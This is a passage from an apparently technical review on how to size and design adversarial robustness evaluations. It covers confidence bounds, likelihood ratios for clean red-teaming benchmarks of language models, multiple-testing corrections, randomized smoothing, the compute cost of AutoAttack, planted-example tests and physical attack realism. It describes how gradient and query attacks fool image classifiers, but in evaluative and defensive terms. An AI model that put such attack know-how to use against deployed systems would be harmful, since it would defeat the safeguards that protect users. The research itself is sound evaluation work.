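Testing each image against a single configuration does better with the same number of trials. If 10,000 images are each tested against one of the 100 configurations, picked at random, and no attack succeeds, the result bounds the average success rate at 0.03%. The average number of working configurations per image is then at most 100 × 0.03% = 0.03, so at most 3% of images can have one or more.

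| Clean result from 10,000 trials | Upper bound on average success | Upper bound on share vulnerable to any of the 100 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 images, one random configuration each | 0.03% | 3% |
| 100 images, all 100 configurations each | 3% | 3% |

When no attack succeeds, the sweep is therefore no more informative about the worst case than the single-configuration test, and it is far less informative about the average. Its advantage is that it needs only 100 images, which matters if someone has to build a scene for each one.

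Neither design provides evidence about attacks outside the set, and finding no successful attack may only mean that the attacks were weak. One of Croce and Hein's four attacks never succeeded on a classifier that another fooled on most images. When a language model samples its responses, an attack that fails once may still succeed with the same configuration on the same prompt.

### How much a clean benchmark changes the odds

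*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much a clean red-teaming result should change someone's opinion of a model, which a confidence bound does not measure. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a model produce harmful output. The paper is a preprint from the research laboratory of APIsec, a security company.

Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model. Under one it fails on 0.1% of prompts, and under the other on 0.05%. A common benchmark called AdvBench has 520 prompts. The chance of no failure on any of them is 0.999⁵²⁰ = 59% at the higher rate and 0.9995⁵²⁰ = 77% at the lower one. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio,

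Λ = (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰ = 0.77.

The odds after the test are the odds before it multiplied by Λ. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely would lower the probability of the higher one from 50% to 44%, so the clean result is only weak evidence against it.

Kaur uses the term evidential ceiling for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds under a fixed budget. For a benchmark, no result argues more strongly for safety than a clean one. If the higher rate is p, the lower rate is rp and n trials are all clean, then

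ln Λ = n·ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] ≈ −np(1 − r),

since ln(1 − p) is close to −p for small p. Bringing Λ down to a chosen threshold τ therefore takes about −ln τ/[p(1 − r)] trials. A budget of N trials cannot do it if p is below

p_min ≈ −ln τ/[N(1 − r)].

With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, p_min is 0.693/50,000, or about 1.4 failures per 100,000 prompts. For rarer failures, 100,000 clean trials (trials without a failure) cannot halve the odds of the higher rate. Common failures need far fewer trials. If the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, 138 clean prompts halve the odds of the 1% rate and 458 cut them to a tenth.

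The derivation is correct, but the boundary depends on τ and r as well as on the budget. A regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs τ = 0.01, which raises p_min to about 9 per 100,000. Comparing p with a rate of zero instead of p/2 would halve p_min. The conclusion that "no feasible benchmark certifies safety" therefore depends on which two rates are compared and on the standard of evidence.

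One of the paper's comparisons is misleading. Kaur writes that a clean result outweighs a single observed failure when failures are common, by a factor of 1.4 for 520 prompts and a rate of 1%. But both results favour the safer hypothesis here, because we would expect 5.2 failures at a rate of 1% and 2.6 at 0.5%. For the rarer pair of rates, 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure does count against the model and multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 1.54. Kaur mentions this change of direction only later in the paper.

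All these figures assume independent trials, but benchmark prompts often come from a few templates. For families of 25 similar prompts with a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, which would reduce 520 prompts to an effective 153 and raise Λ from 0.77 to 0.93, making already weak evidence weaker. Kaur warns that an effective sample size is only a rough substitute here and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own failure rate. With the same correlation, that model gives a Λ of about 0.88, which is still weaker evidence than the original 0.77.

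Published results can also be unclear about what was counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a language model from 2023, reports a response worse than a fixed refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. As Kaur points out, the testers had sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total. The 95% interval for the share of prompts with such a response is 0.33% to 3.09%. The share of harmful responses matters more to users, but it can't be calculated because the card doesn't give their number.

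When an attacker adapts each attempt to the last, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if one expert makes a hundred attempts. An independent repetition requires starting again with another person or random seed. A single campaign can still provide strong evidence. If it would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed campaign gives a likelihood ratio of Λ = 0.1/0.9 = 0.11. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the campaign would succeed equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure would provide no evidence. Researchers can estimate the success rate against unsafe models by attacking a model they know to be vulnerable. Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report this rate.

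### False positives among many configurations

Large sweeps also make it easy to find effects that don't exist. Suppose someone ran all 5,400 combinations that Phute and colleagues sampled from, and tested in each one whether the optimised texture worked better than a random one. If it never did, about 270 of the tests would still be significant at the 5% level. This expected number is the same whether or not the tests are independent. But if every combination uses the same few samples, the actual number could be far higher or close to zero, depending on which samples the study drew.

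The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, m. However the tests are correlated, the probability of at least one false positive cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is m × 0.05/m = 5%. For 5,400 tests, the p-value has to be below 0.0000093, so an effect has to exceed 4.43 standard errors instead of 1.96. Keeping 80% power for an effect of a given size then takes about 3.5 times as many samples per cell.

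Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. It limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, usually to 5%. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the researcher sorts the p-values from all m tests from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05·k/m, and counts the k smallest p-values as discoveries. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for common kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version allows any correlation, but for 5,400 tests it would divide each threshold 0.05·k/m by about 9.

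The difference is large when many effects are real. In the calculation below, 400 of the 5,400 cells have a real effect, and an uncorrected test would have 80% power to detect each one.

| Method | p-value needed | Real effects found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 320 | 250 |
| False discovery rate of 5% | about 0.0013 | about 136 | about 7 |
| Bonferroni | 0.0000093 | about 20 | 0.05 |

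Bonferroni suits a study with a few planned comparisons, or one in which a single false claim would do serious harm, such as a report that a particular sticker defeats a product's camera. False-discovery control suits a screening stage that picks out promising cells for a second test. Seven false leads among 143 do little harm if testing on new samples will rule them out. With either method, m has to count every test the researcher ran, including those not reported in the paper.

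Many sweeps don't need 5,400 tests. To find out if weather matters, a researcher can test that factor once, with the trials from all cells, and use the cell-by-cell search only for exploration.

### Worst case per sample or best attack overall

Attack studies use two kinds of maximum. The first is the worst outcome for each sample across all the attacks, which gives the any-success rate. This rate is a legitimate estimand because the maximum is part of its definition. A new sample would face the same attacks and would also count as a success if any of them worked. Trying 50 attacks raises the rate, and the increase is real because more samples are vulnerable to at least one attack.

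A study that tries many attacks can also report the success rate of the single best one, chosen by comparing scores on the test samples. Luck biases this score upwards, as it does for a configuration selected by a search. Suppose 50 independent attacks each have a true success rate of 50% and each runs on 100 samples. Each score has a standard error of 5 points, and the highest of the 50 lies on average 2.25 standard errors above the true rate, so the best attack scores about 61%. In about three out of four such studies, the ordinary 95% interval around that score would exclude the true value. If the same attacks ran on one shared set of samples with independent outcomes, the any-success rate, which is the share of samples that at least one attack breaks, would correctly be almost 100%.

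More samples reduce the bias. With 1,000 samples per attack, the highest-scoring attack scores about 53.6%. Correlation between the attacks also reduces the bias, because a lucky set of samples then raises all the scores together. At a correlation of 0.5, the highest score on 100 shared samples is about 58%.

Scoring the best variant on held-out samples, which were not used to choose it, removes the selection bias. If 100 samples are split in half, the score on the 50 held-out samples has a standard error of about 7 points, so collecting additional samples is better where possible. If the researcher looks at the held-out score and then changes the attack, the next score on those samples may be biased again. A patch's success rate may also be biased if it is measured on the images used to optimise the patch.

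### Randomized smoothing: a guarantee for each image

All the bounds so far describe populations of samples. Randomized smoothing instead provides a guarantee for each image, but it requires a change to the classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value and let an ordinary classifier label many noisy copies of the image. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. If that label has probability p_A under the noise, with p_A above one half, no change to the image smaller than

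R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The size of a change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

The guarantee works because moving the image by δ moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap heavily, which limits how far the label's probability can fall. In the worst case, the boundary between labels is flat and perpendicular to δ, and the probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ). This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than R.

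Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noise draws to guess the most common label, then 100,000 fresh draws, which serve as held-out samples, to find a lower confidence bound on its probability. For any image, the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false guarantee. Over the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, that allows up to ten false guarantees on average.

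If σ is 1 and 99,000 of 100,000 draws agree, the certified radius is 2.29. If 990 of 1,000 agree, the radius is 1.98, because fewer draws give a looser confidence bound. The zero-success calculation applies even when all 100,000 draws agree. At an error rate of 0.1% instead of 5%, the other labels could have a combined probability of up to 6.9/100,000, which limits the radius to 3.8σ.

Certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet on a single graphics card from that time. Cohen and colleagues certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images but only 500 from ImageNet. Certifying 50,000 ImageNet images at that speed would take about 64 days.

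Using fewer draws per image would allow more images to be tested with the same compute, but it reduces the certified radius. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) reports that going from 10,000 draws to 1,000 reduced the average radius by 13 to 19% on CIFAR-10 and by 18 to 30% on ImageNet, depending on the noise level. For estimating how robust a classifier is across many images, testing ten times as many may well be worth that loss.

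Stopping early saves even more when the only question is whether an image is robust at one given radius. But an ordinary confidence interval is valid for only one look at the data. Checking after 100 draws and again after 1,000 means running two tests, each with its own chance of error. One solution is a Bonferroni correction over a few planned stages. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, instead uses confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at every stage simultaneously. One version checks the data after 2, 4, 8 and so on draws, and allots α/[k(k + 1)] of the permitted error α to the kth check, which comes after 2^k draws. These amounts never add up to more than α, however long the test runs.

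Another version of Voráček's method needed 531 draws on average to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image was robust at a radius of 0.5. An earlier method with four planned stages needed 1,976, and the standard procedure always uses 100,000. The saving is possible because most images are clearly above or below the threshold. It would be smaller for a study measuring the exact radius of every image.

Other methods save compute by weakening the guarantee. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) reduces the forward passes per input from 2,000 to 51, using 50 to determine the label and one to determine whether to certify it. However, its error rate is then guaranteed only on average over inputs, not for each input separately.

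The guarantees also cover only small changes. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images as correctly classified within an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 8/255, as in Rossolini's experiments, produces an ℓ2 norm of about 12, 24 times that radius. A visible patch can produce an even larger norm. Other smoothing methods exist for patches, but each guarantee covers only the kind of change it was proved for, and none applies to the original classifier without smoothing.

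### Tower robustness: average correctness near the test images

Hypothesis tests on random perturbations work with any classifier. *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) defines tower robustness as the probability that a model correctly classifies a random neighbour of a random image, where a neighbour is any image within a set distance. The name comes from the tower law, which gives an overall average by averaging within each neighbourhood and then across all of them.

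For each test image, Mu and Lim draw random neighbours and use an exact binomial test to decide whether the model misclassifies at most a fraction κ of the whole neighbourhood. With κ = 0.1 and a significance level α of 0.1, an image passes after 22 draws without an error, since 0.9²² is just below 0.1. If S is the share of images that pass, their bounds are

(1 − κ)(S − α)/(1 + α) < tower robustness < 1 − κ + κS/(1 − α).

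The lower bound relies on the model being right on at least a fraction 1 − κ of the neighbours of every image that should pass. The rest of the expression corrects for images that pass by chance. A sign error in the proof makes the published denominator wrong; it should be 1 − α. The published bound is still valid because it is lower than the correct one. If 95% of images pass, the published bound is 70% and the corrected one is 85%. The upper bound is slightly above 100% in this case, so it is uninformative.

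In tests on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, a model trained on random perturbations with extra weight on the worst ones had the highest lower bound, 90.6%. A model trained on gradient attacks was second, with slightly over 80%. The bounds don't account for sampling error in S, but with 10,000 images its standard error is at most half a percentage point.

Classifying one random neighbour of each of the 10,000 images is a simpler way to estimate only the average, tower robustness, again with a standard error of at most half a percentage point. Testing many neighbours per image is worthwhile for estimating a different quantity, the share of images whose own failure rate is below κ. Attack studies involve the same choice between more samples and more configurations.

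Tower robustness is an average, so a high value does not rule out an attack that succeeds on every image. The same is true in Rossolini's comparison of noise with gradient attacks.

### Estimating very rare failures

Random draws become inefficient when failures are rare. If a model fails on one noise draw in a million, estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 million draws, because that precision requires about 100 failures.

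Importance sampling draws test conditions from a distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for this by giving each failure a weight of f/g, where f is the condition's probability density in actual use and g is its density in the test. Suppose a detector's score follows a standard normal distribution and the detector fails when the score is above 4.75, which happens about once in a million draws. If the test centres its draws on 4.75, the detector fails about half the time, and about 540 weighted draws give the same precision as the 100 million.

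This works so well because we know where the failures are. If the detector also failed below −4.75, the true rate would be twice as high, but draws centred on +4.75 would almost never reach that region. The estimate would then be half the true rate, and the error bar would not show the problem. Mixing some ordinary draws and several different centres into the test is safer but less efficient.

Splitting reaches rare failures in stages. It needs a graded score, such as the classifier's margin between the correct label and the next one. The researcher sets increasingly difficult levels so that about a tenth of the draws at each level reach the next. Draws that reach the next level become starting points for new ones, made by small random changes that keep the score beyond that level. Six stages, each with a probability of 0.1, give an overall failure probability of one in a million. With 1,000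 draws per stage, the estimate's relative error is about 23% in the ideal case. The error is larger in practice because draws with a common starting point resemble each other. 6,000 ordinary random draws would almost certainly include no failures.

Efficient estimates don't always come with reliable bounds. Cohen and colleagues considered a faster method that Webb and colleagues proposed in 2019 for estimating failure rates under noise, but decided against it because it appeared to lack formal high-probability guarantees.

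Both methods estimate a failure probability under a stated distribution. If the test distribution omits the densest fog on the road, even a precise estimate is for the wrong conditions. An attacker searches for a failure instead of drawing from the distribution. Take a classifier with a flat boundary at distance r from a 224 × 224 colour image. A gradient attack of length r reaches the boundary in one step. Random noise of the same typical length spreads over 150,528 pixel values, so its component towards the boundary has a standard deviation of only r/388. An error would require a deviation 388 times that size, which has a probability below 10^-32,000. An estimate of zero failures under this noise would be almost exactly right, even though the gradient attack always succeeds.

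## Dividing a compute budget between attack strength and test coverage

The calculations so far have mostly treated all trials as equally expensive. But a digital attack may run an image through the model thousands of times before it produces a single outcome, so researchers can spend a budget on stronger trials as well as on more of them. The cost of an evaluation is roughly

cost = samples × configurations × restarts × steps × cost per pass.

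A forward pass computes the model's output for an image, and a backward pass computes the gradient that the attack uses to change the image. Each step of a gradient attack typically takes one of each. Attacking 10,000 images in one configuration, with 5 restarts of 100 steps, takes 5 million steps, or 10 million passes. With 500 steps per restart, the same budget covers only 2,000 images. In a rendered scene, the compute per pass also includes rendering (see the section on physically realistic testing).

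### AutoAttack step by step

AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks, is the usual standard for such tests. The four attacks have fixed settings, so nobody has to tune them for a new model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at one fixed attack strength ε.

The first attack, APGD-CE, takes 100 gradient steps and pulls the image back whenever it moves further than ε from the original. It starts with large steps and checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and so on. If fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check increased the model's error, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

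The second attack, targeted APGD, searches in the same way but measures the error differently. APGD-CE uses cross-entropy, the usual training error, whose gradient can become so small for a very confident model that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with a robust accuracy of 79.7% under APGD-CE, barely below its clean accuracy of 81.3%, but only 41.2% under targeted APGD. Their alternative error measure is the difference of logits ratio,

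DLR = −(z_y − max z_i)/(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z_y is the model's score for the correct class, max z_i is the highest score among the other classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest scores overall. Multiplying all scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so extreme confidence can't hide the gradient. AutoAttack uses a variant that pushes the image towards one chosen wrong class, and runs it for the nine most likely wrong classes with 100 steps each.

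The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, again with 100 steps for each of nine target classes. The fourth, Square, uses no gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that bring the image closer to being misclassified.

To save compute, each attack runs only on the images on which all earlier attacks failed. The table shows the estimated compute for RST, a CIFAR-10 classifier by Carmon and colleagues that labels 8,969 of the 10,000 test images correctly. Each FAB step is assumed to take two forward passes and one backward pass.

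| Attack | Images attacked | Passes per image | Passes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 8,969 | 200 | 1.8 million |
| Targeted APGD | 6,174 | 1,800 | 11.1 million |
| FAB | about 5,954 | 2,700 | 16.1 million |
| Square | about 5,953 | 5,000 | 29.8 million |

The sum is 58.8 million passes. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports the same total for the same model, with 47.1 million forward and 11.7 million backward passes.

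Skipping broken images doesn't change the robust accuracy, because an image broken by one attack counts as a failure regardless of later attacks. But it leaves no usable success rate for the later attacks. Run alone, FAB breaks 33% of the correctly classified images and Square breaks 26%. Run in sequence, they broke at most one image between them, because the first two attacks had already broken nearly all the images that FAB or Square could break. If Square had run first, its measured success rate would have been 26%. Comparing the attacks requires running each of them on all 8,969 images, which takes about 87 million passes, 48% more than with skipping.

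The number of passes also rises with the model's robustness, because an image that fails immediately takes about 200 and one that survives every attack takes about 9,700. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured AutoAttack's average at 195 passes per image for a model with no robustness and 7,566 for a model with a robust accuracy of 77.1%.

For ImageNet, Croce and Hein tested only 1,000 images. Their model classified 634 of these correctly; 310 survived APGD-CE, 277 survived targeted APGD alone, and 276 survived all four attacks. The same calculation gives 2.8 million passes, which would take 47 minutes at 1,000 passes per second. At that speed, the full validation set of 50,000 images would take 39 hours, and RST on CIFAR-10 would take 16 hours. Actual speeds depend on the model and the hardware.

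Models with built-in randomness need another factor in the formula. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every APGD step for such models, so each step takes 20 times as much compute. For one slow defence of this type, they cut the test to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

### More samples cannot correct a weak attack

Weak attacks overstate robust accuracy because they miss some of the vulnerable images. If b is the share of images that a stronger attack would have broken and p is the measured robust accuracy, the mean squared error of the result is about

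b² + p(1 − p)/n.

Only the second term shrinks as the number of images n grows. The two terms are equal at n = p(1 − p)/b², so beyond that number the attack's weakness contributes more error than sampling does.

For a CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues, APGD-CE alone gives a robust accuracy of 57.1%, while all four attacks together give 43.5%. This 13.6-point gap is larger than the standard error for any test of 14 or more images. Running APGD-CE alone on all 10,000 images would reduce the standard error to half a point but still overstate robust accuracy by at least 13.6 points.

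The next table shows how much each attack alone overstates robust accuracy compared with all four together. It uses Croce and Hein's results for 25 CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255.

| Attack alone | Passes per surviving image | Median gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 200 | 3.0 points | 89.5 points |
| Targeted APGD | 1,800 | 0.03 points | 4.3 points |
| FAB | 2,700 | 0.6 points | 57.9 points |
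| Square | 5,000 | 10.1 points | 71.2 points |

The attack that uses the most passes has the largest median gap, so the number of passes is a poor measure of strength. Square is still useful as a safeguard because it can succeed where misleading gradients cause the other three attacks to fail. Published evaluations have often overestimated robust accuracy by similar amounts. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 models without built-in randomness, and the difference was more than 10 points for 13 of them.

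### Planting an adversarial example

The developer of a new defence can't look up the gap between their attack's result and a stronger attack's, because no stronger result exists yet. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing the model so that an adversarial example is sure to exist, then checking whether the attack finds it.

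For each test image, the researcher creates many random variants, some well inside the permitted distance ε and others exactly at that distance. The defended model, without its last layer, converts every variant into a list of features. The researcher then trains a new last layer to separate the inner variants from the outer ones, and keeps the image only if this layer classifies every variant correctly. The original image belongs to the inner group, so every outer variant is now an adversarial example for it.

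The researcher then runs the attack from the original evaluation on this modified model, and the test score is the share of images on which it succeeds. Since every image has an adversarial example, a strong attack should succeed almost every time. As a control, the researcher tries about as many random changes as the attack made queries. If these succeed too, the test was too easy to show whether the attack is strong.

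The original evaluations of 11 of the 13 published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of these defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks. An evaluation that fails the test provides little evidence that the defence is strong, though the failure doesn't prove that the defence is weak.

The test has two versions for defences that include a detector to reject suspicious images. In one, the planted example is an image that the detector accepts. In the other, the attack has to find an image that the detector rejects, which exposes attacks that ignore the detector.

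Passing the test is necessary but not sufficient, because the test replaces the model's last layer and so can miss a problem that the original last layer causes. Zimmermann and colleagues reduce this risk by scaling the new layer's scores to the original range, because very large or small scores can make weak attacks fail.

Later benchmarks instead compare each attack with the best result from a large pool of attacks. This works for existing models but helps less with an unusual new one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) describes a defence that classifies an image by its distance to a typical example of each class, computed partly from the other images in the same batch. The classes assigned to those images can change abruptly, so gradients are unreliable. Wang therefore attacks two smoother stand-ins for the model, tests the resulting images on the real model, and also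 runs the Square attack.

This is a serious attempt at a strong evaluation. The defence raised measured robust accuracy by 0.4 to 5.6 points over the original models, which Wang attacked with the same settings. But attacks with the same settings can miss more vulnerable images on one model than on another. If they missed two percentage points more on the new models than on the originals, 6 of the 11 reported gains would disappear. A planted-example test on both versions would show whether the attacks work equally well on them.

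### Comparing attacks at equal budgets

Papers that introduce a new attack often give it more passes through the model than its competitors. Cinà, Rony and colleagues avoided this in *AttackBench* by allowing every attack at most 2,000 passes per image. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine classifiers, using all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 from ImageNet. They report over 800 configurations, although their counts for the two datasets (510 and 140) total 650.

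Their measure, optimality, covers all attack strengths at once. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives a falling curve, and a stronger attack leaves a smaller area A under it. Let A* be the area when each image counts as broken at the smallest ε that any attack in the pool achieved. Then

optimality = (ρ₀ε₀ − A)/(ρ₀ε₀ − A*),

where ρ₀ is the clean accuracy and ε₀ the strength at which the pool has broken every image. An optimality of 100% means that the attack matched the best known result at every strength.

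The same attack performed very differently in different implementations. On CIFAR-10, with changes limited by their total size over all pixels (the ℓ1 norm), the original APGD code reached an optimality of 90.9%, while the version in the ART library reached only 26%. ART makes five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the passes before the search had tried smaller values of ε. Extra restarts can therefore weaken an attack under a fixed budget. A paper should name the library, version and settings it used, because "APGD with 2,000 passes" could describe either result.

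Passes are also an imperfect measure of running time. In the ℓ1 tests on ImageNet, APGD took 1,366 passes and 1,086 seconds, while the PDPGD attack took 1,998 passes but only 339 seconds. Their optimality was nearly the same, at 98.0% and 97.3%. For anyone paying for GPU hours, timing the code on a few images before choosing an attack is a better way to compare running times than counting passes.

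No single attack reached 100%, which is a reason to combine several. Scionis and colleagues built combinations for fixed budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. Their attacks look for the smallest change that fools the model, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every ε, while AutoAttack has to run again for each ε. A program starts with an empty combination and, at each stage, either adds an attack or extends the run of one already included, whichever gains the most optimality per extra pass. Scionis and colleagues chose the combinations on 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model.

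The table shows how much the measured robust accuracy of those 13 models fell as the budget grew, at AutoAttack's usual values of ε. An ℓ∞ bound limits how much any pixel value can change.

| Norm | Average fall, 4,000 to 8,000 passes | Average fall, 8,000 to 12,000 passes | Largest fall, 4,000 to 12,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.04 points | 0.07 points | 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 0.4 points | 0.1 points | 1.5 points |
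| ℓ1 | 1.1 points | 0.4 points | 3.2 points |

Whether the extra passes are worthwhile therefore depends on the norm. With 12 million passes, a researcher can attack 1,000 images with 12,000 passes each or 3,000 images with 4,000 each. One of the ImageNet models had a robust accuracy of 54.1% under ℓ∞ at all three budgets, so the larger sample is clearly better because it lowers the standard error from 1.6 to 0.9 points. Under ℓ1, the same model scored 35.2% with 4,000 passes and 32.0% with 12,000. The larger sample would have a standard error of about 0.9 points, but it would overstate the robust accuracy by at least 3.2 points, so the smaller sample is better.

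A robust accuracy estimate that has stopped changing may still be too high. With 12,000 passes, the combinations matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models under ℓ2 but on only 5 under ℓ∞. For another ImageNet model under ℓ∞, the 12,000-pass combination gave a robust accuracy of 33.1%, while AutoAttack gave 32.2% with an average of 3,244 passes. The attack pool also contains only gradient attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that it can't properly evaluate defences that hide their gradients.

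They suggest using the smallest budget to reject weak candidates early. If a new defence attacked with 4,000 passes already looks worse than an established one attacked with 12,000, more passes can only lower the new defence's score. Stopping there saves two thirds of the compute for clear losers. They call the outcome final, but it is final only for this set of attacks and images. A different attack could still lower the established defence's score below the new one's.

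### What the usual shortcuts save and what they cost

Researchers who don't have enough compute for a full evaluation usually test fewer images, run fewer attack steps or leave out an attack. For example, someone might test RST on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 images, with 40 steps instead of 100 and without the Square attack.

| Shortcut | Passes | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8 million | standard error of 0.5 points |
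| 2,500 images | 14.7 million | standard error of 1.0 points |
| 40 steps in the three gradient attacks | 41.4 million | unknown, always overstates robustness |
| No Square | 29.0 million | overstates robustness by at most 0.01 points |
| All three | 2.9 million | standard error of 1.0 points, plus the unknown error |

Together, the shortcuts reduce the compute needed by a factor of 20. The smaller sample widens the 95% interval from about 1 to about 1.9 points on either side. For predicting only the result on the full test set, the standard error is 0.85 points, because the sample already contains a quarter of that set's images.

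Leaving out Square barely changes the measured robust accuracy of RST, but nobody would have known that before running it. Omitting it could raise the measured robust accuracy by up to 13.8 points for the CIFAR-10 model on which FAB never succeeded, and by up to 5.6 points for one model for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

The effect of taking 40 steps is harder to predict. APGD's search schedule depends on the total number of steps, so a 40-step run differs from the first 40 steps of a 100-step run. The shorter run makes its first check after 9 steps instead of 22 and has less time to explore before it narrows the search.

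The closest measurements come from Liu and colleagues, who tested an older attack, PGD, with two budgets. They also developed Adaptive Auto Attack (A³), which uses its steps more efficiently. A³ records which starting directions led to successful attacks in its first run and uses similar directions more often in later runs. At each restart, it also stops attacking the images that seem furthest from being misclassified, dropping up to 97% of images by the end.

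| CIFAR-10 model | PGD, 4 runs of 25 steps | PGD, 5 runs of 100 steps | A³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLPE | 60.8% | 60.7% | 59.5% |
| Self-adaptive | 54.4% | 54.3% | 53.2% |
| OAAT | 51.7% | 51.5% | 51.0% |
| Feature Scatter | 54.6% | 53.0% | 36.3% |

Running PGD for five times as many steps lowered the first three results by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, although a better attack could lower them by another 0.5 to 1.2 points. For Feature Scatter, the longer PGD runs still overstated robust accuracy by at least 16 points. Across all 35 CIFAR-10 models, the shorter PGD runs overstated robust accuracy by a median of 1.2 points compared with A³, and by 18 to 52 points for the four models with the largest gaps.

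For an ordinary model, a weak attack and a quarter-size sample cause errors of similar size, around one point. The sampling error is much easier to accept because it can make the defence look either stronger or weaker than it is, and an error bar shows its likely size. The error from a weak attack always makes the defence look stronger and doesn't appear in any error bar. It is also largest for unusual defences, which are often the ones a paper proposes.

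A³ shows that some compute savings barely weaken an attack. It did at least as well as AutoAttack on every model tested. For RST, it needed 6.1 million passes, about a tenth of AutoAttack's total, and gave a slightly lower robust accuracy (59.4% against 59.5%). Abandoning hard images is a reasonable risk because they are counted as robust, so any error can only overstate robust accuracy. The saving was smaller on difficult defences such as Feature Scatter, where A³ needed 16.5 million passes compared with AutoAttack's 38.2 million. A³ also relies on gradients throughout, so it doesn't replace a gradient-free check.

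### Set the attack strength first, then the sample size

A researcher can settle most of these questions with a pilot of about 500 random images. The pilot starts with a planted-example test, because tuning the sample size is pointless if the attack can't find a known weakness. The researcher then strengthens the attack in stages and counts how many surviving images each stage breaks. Every stage uses the same images, so even small changes are visible.

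The stages should include different kinds of attack. The PGD results above would have looked stable if the only change had been more steps. Another error measure, new target classes and a gradient-free attack are more likely to reveal a gap. If 300 pilot images survive and a much stronger attack breaks none of them, the share of survivors it could break is at most 1% by the 3/n bound, or about 0.6 points of robust accuracy. This is small enough for a study with a standard error of one point, but a study meant to detect half-point differences needs a larger pilot.

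Once a stronger attack no longer changes the result, the rest of the budget should go to testing more images. The pilot also gives the average number of passes per image, which determines how many images the budget will cover.

If the strong attack is too expensive for all of them, it can run on a random part of the survivors. Let s be the share of all images that survive a weak attack, and q the share of those survivors that the strong attack breaks in the random part. The estimated robust accuracy is then

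s × (1 − q).

For RST, APGD-CE leaves s = 61.7% of the 10,000 images unbroken. If the researcher runs the rest of AutoAttack on 1,000 of these survivors, it should break about 36, which gives an estimated robust accuracy of 61.7% × 0.964 = 59.5%. This takes about 11 million passes, and the standard error is 0.6 points. With the same number of passes, the full AutoAttack could test only about 1,900 images, for a standard error of 1.1 points. The researcher must draw the 1,000 survivors at random, because choosing the ones that look easiest to break would make q too high.

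## What limits physically realistic testing

Counting passes through the model is a good way to estimate the compute a digital attack needs, because the passes use almost all of it. In a physically grounded evaluation, each scene must also be built, photographed or reconstructed, and every new view must be rendered or photographed. This extra work often limits a study well before the number of model passes does.

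### Six levels of realism

| Level | Work for a new scene | Work for one more configuration | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted on a photograph | Annotating the object's outline | One edit and one forward pass | Wrong perspective, lighting or blur |
| Differentiable rendering | A 3D model with a texture | One rendering | Simplified lighting and weather |
| Game-engine simulator | A map, objects and camera paths | One rendered frame or sequence | Artificial scenes and materials |
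| Scene reconstructed from photographs | Dozens or hundreds of photographs, then reconstruction | One rendering | Small or distant objects |
| Printed attack | Printing, mounting and a visit to the site | Moving the camera and taking a photograph | Few objects, and conditions that nobody can repeat exactly |
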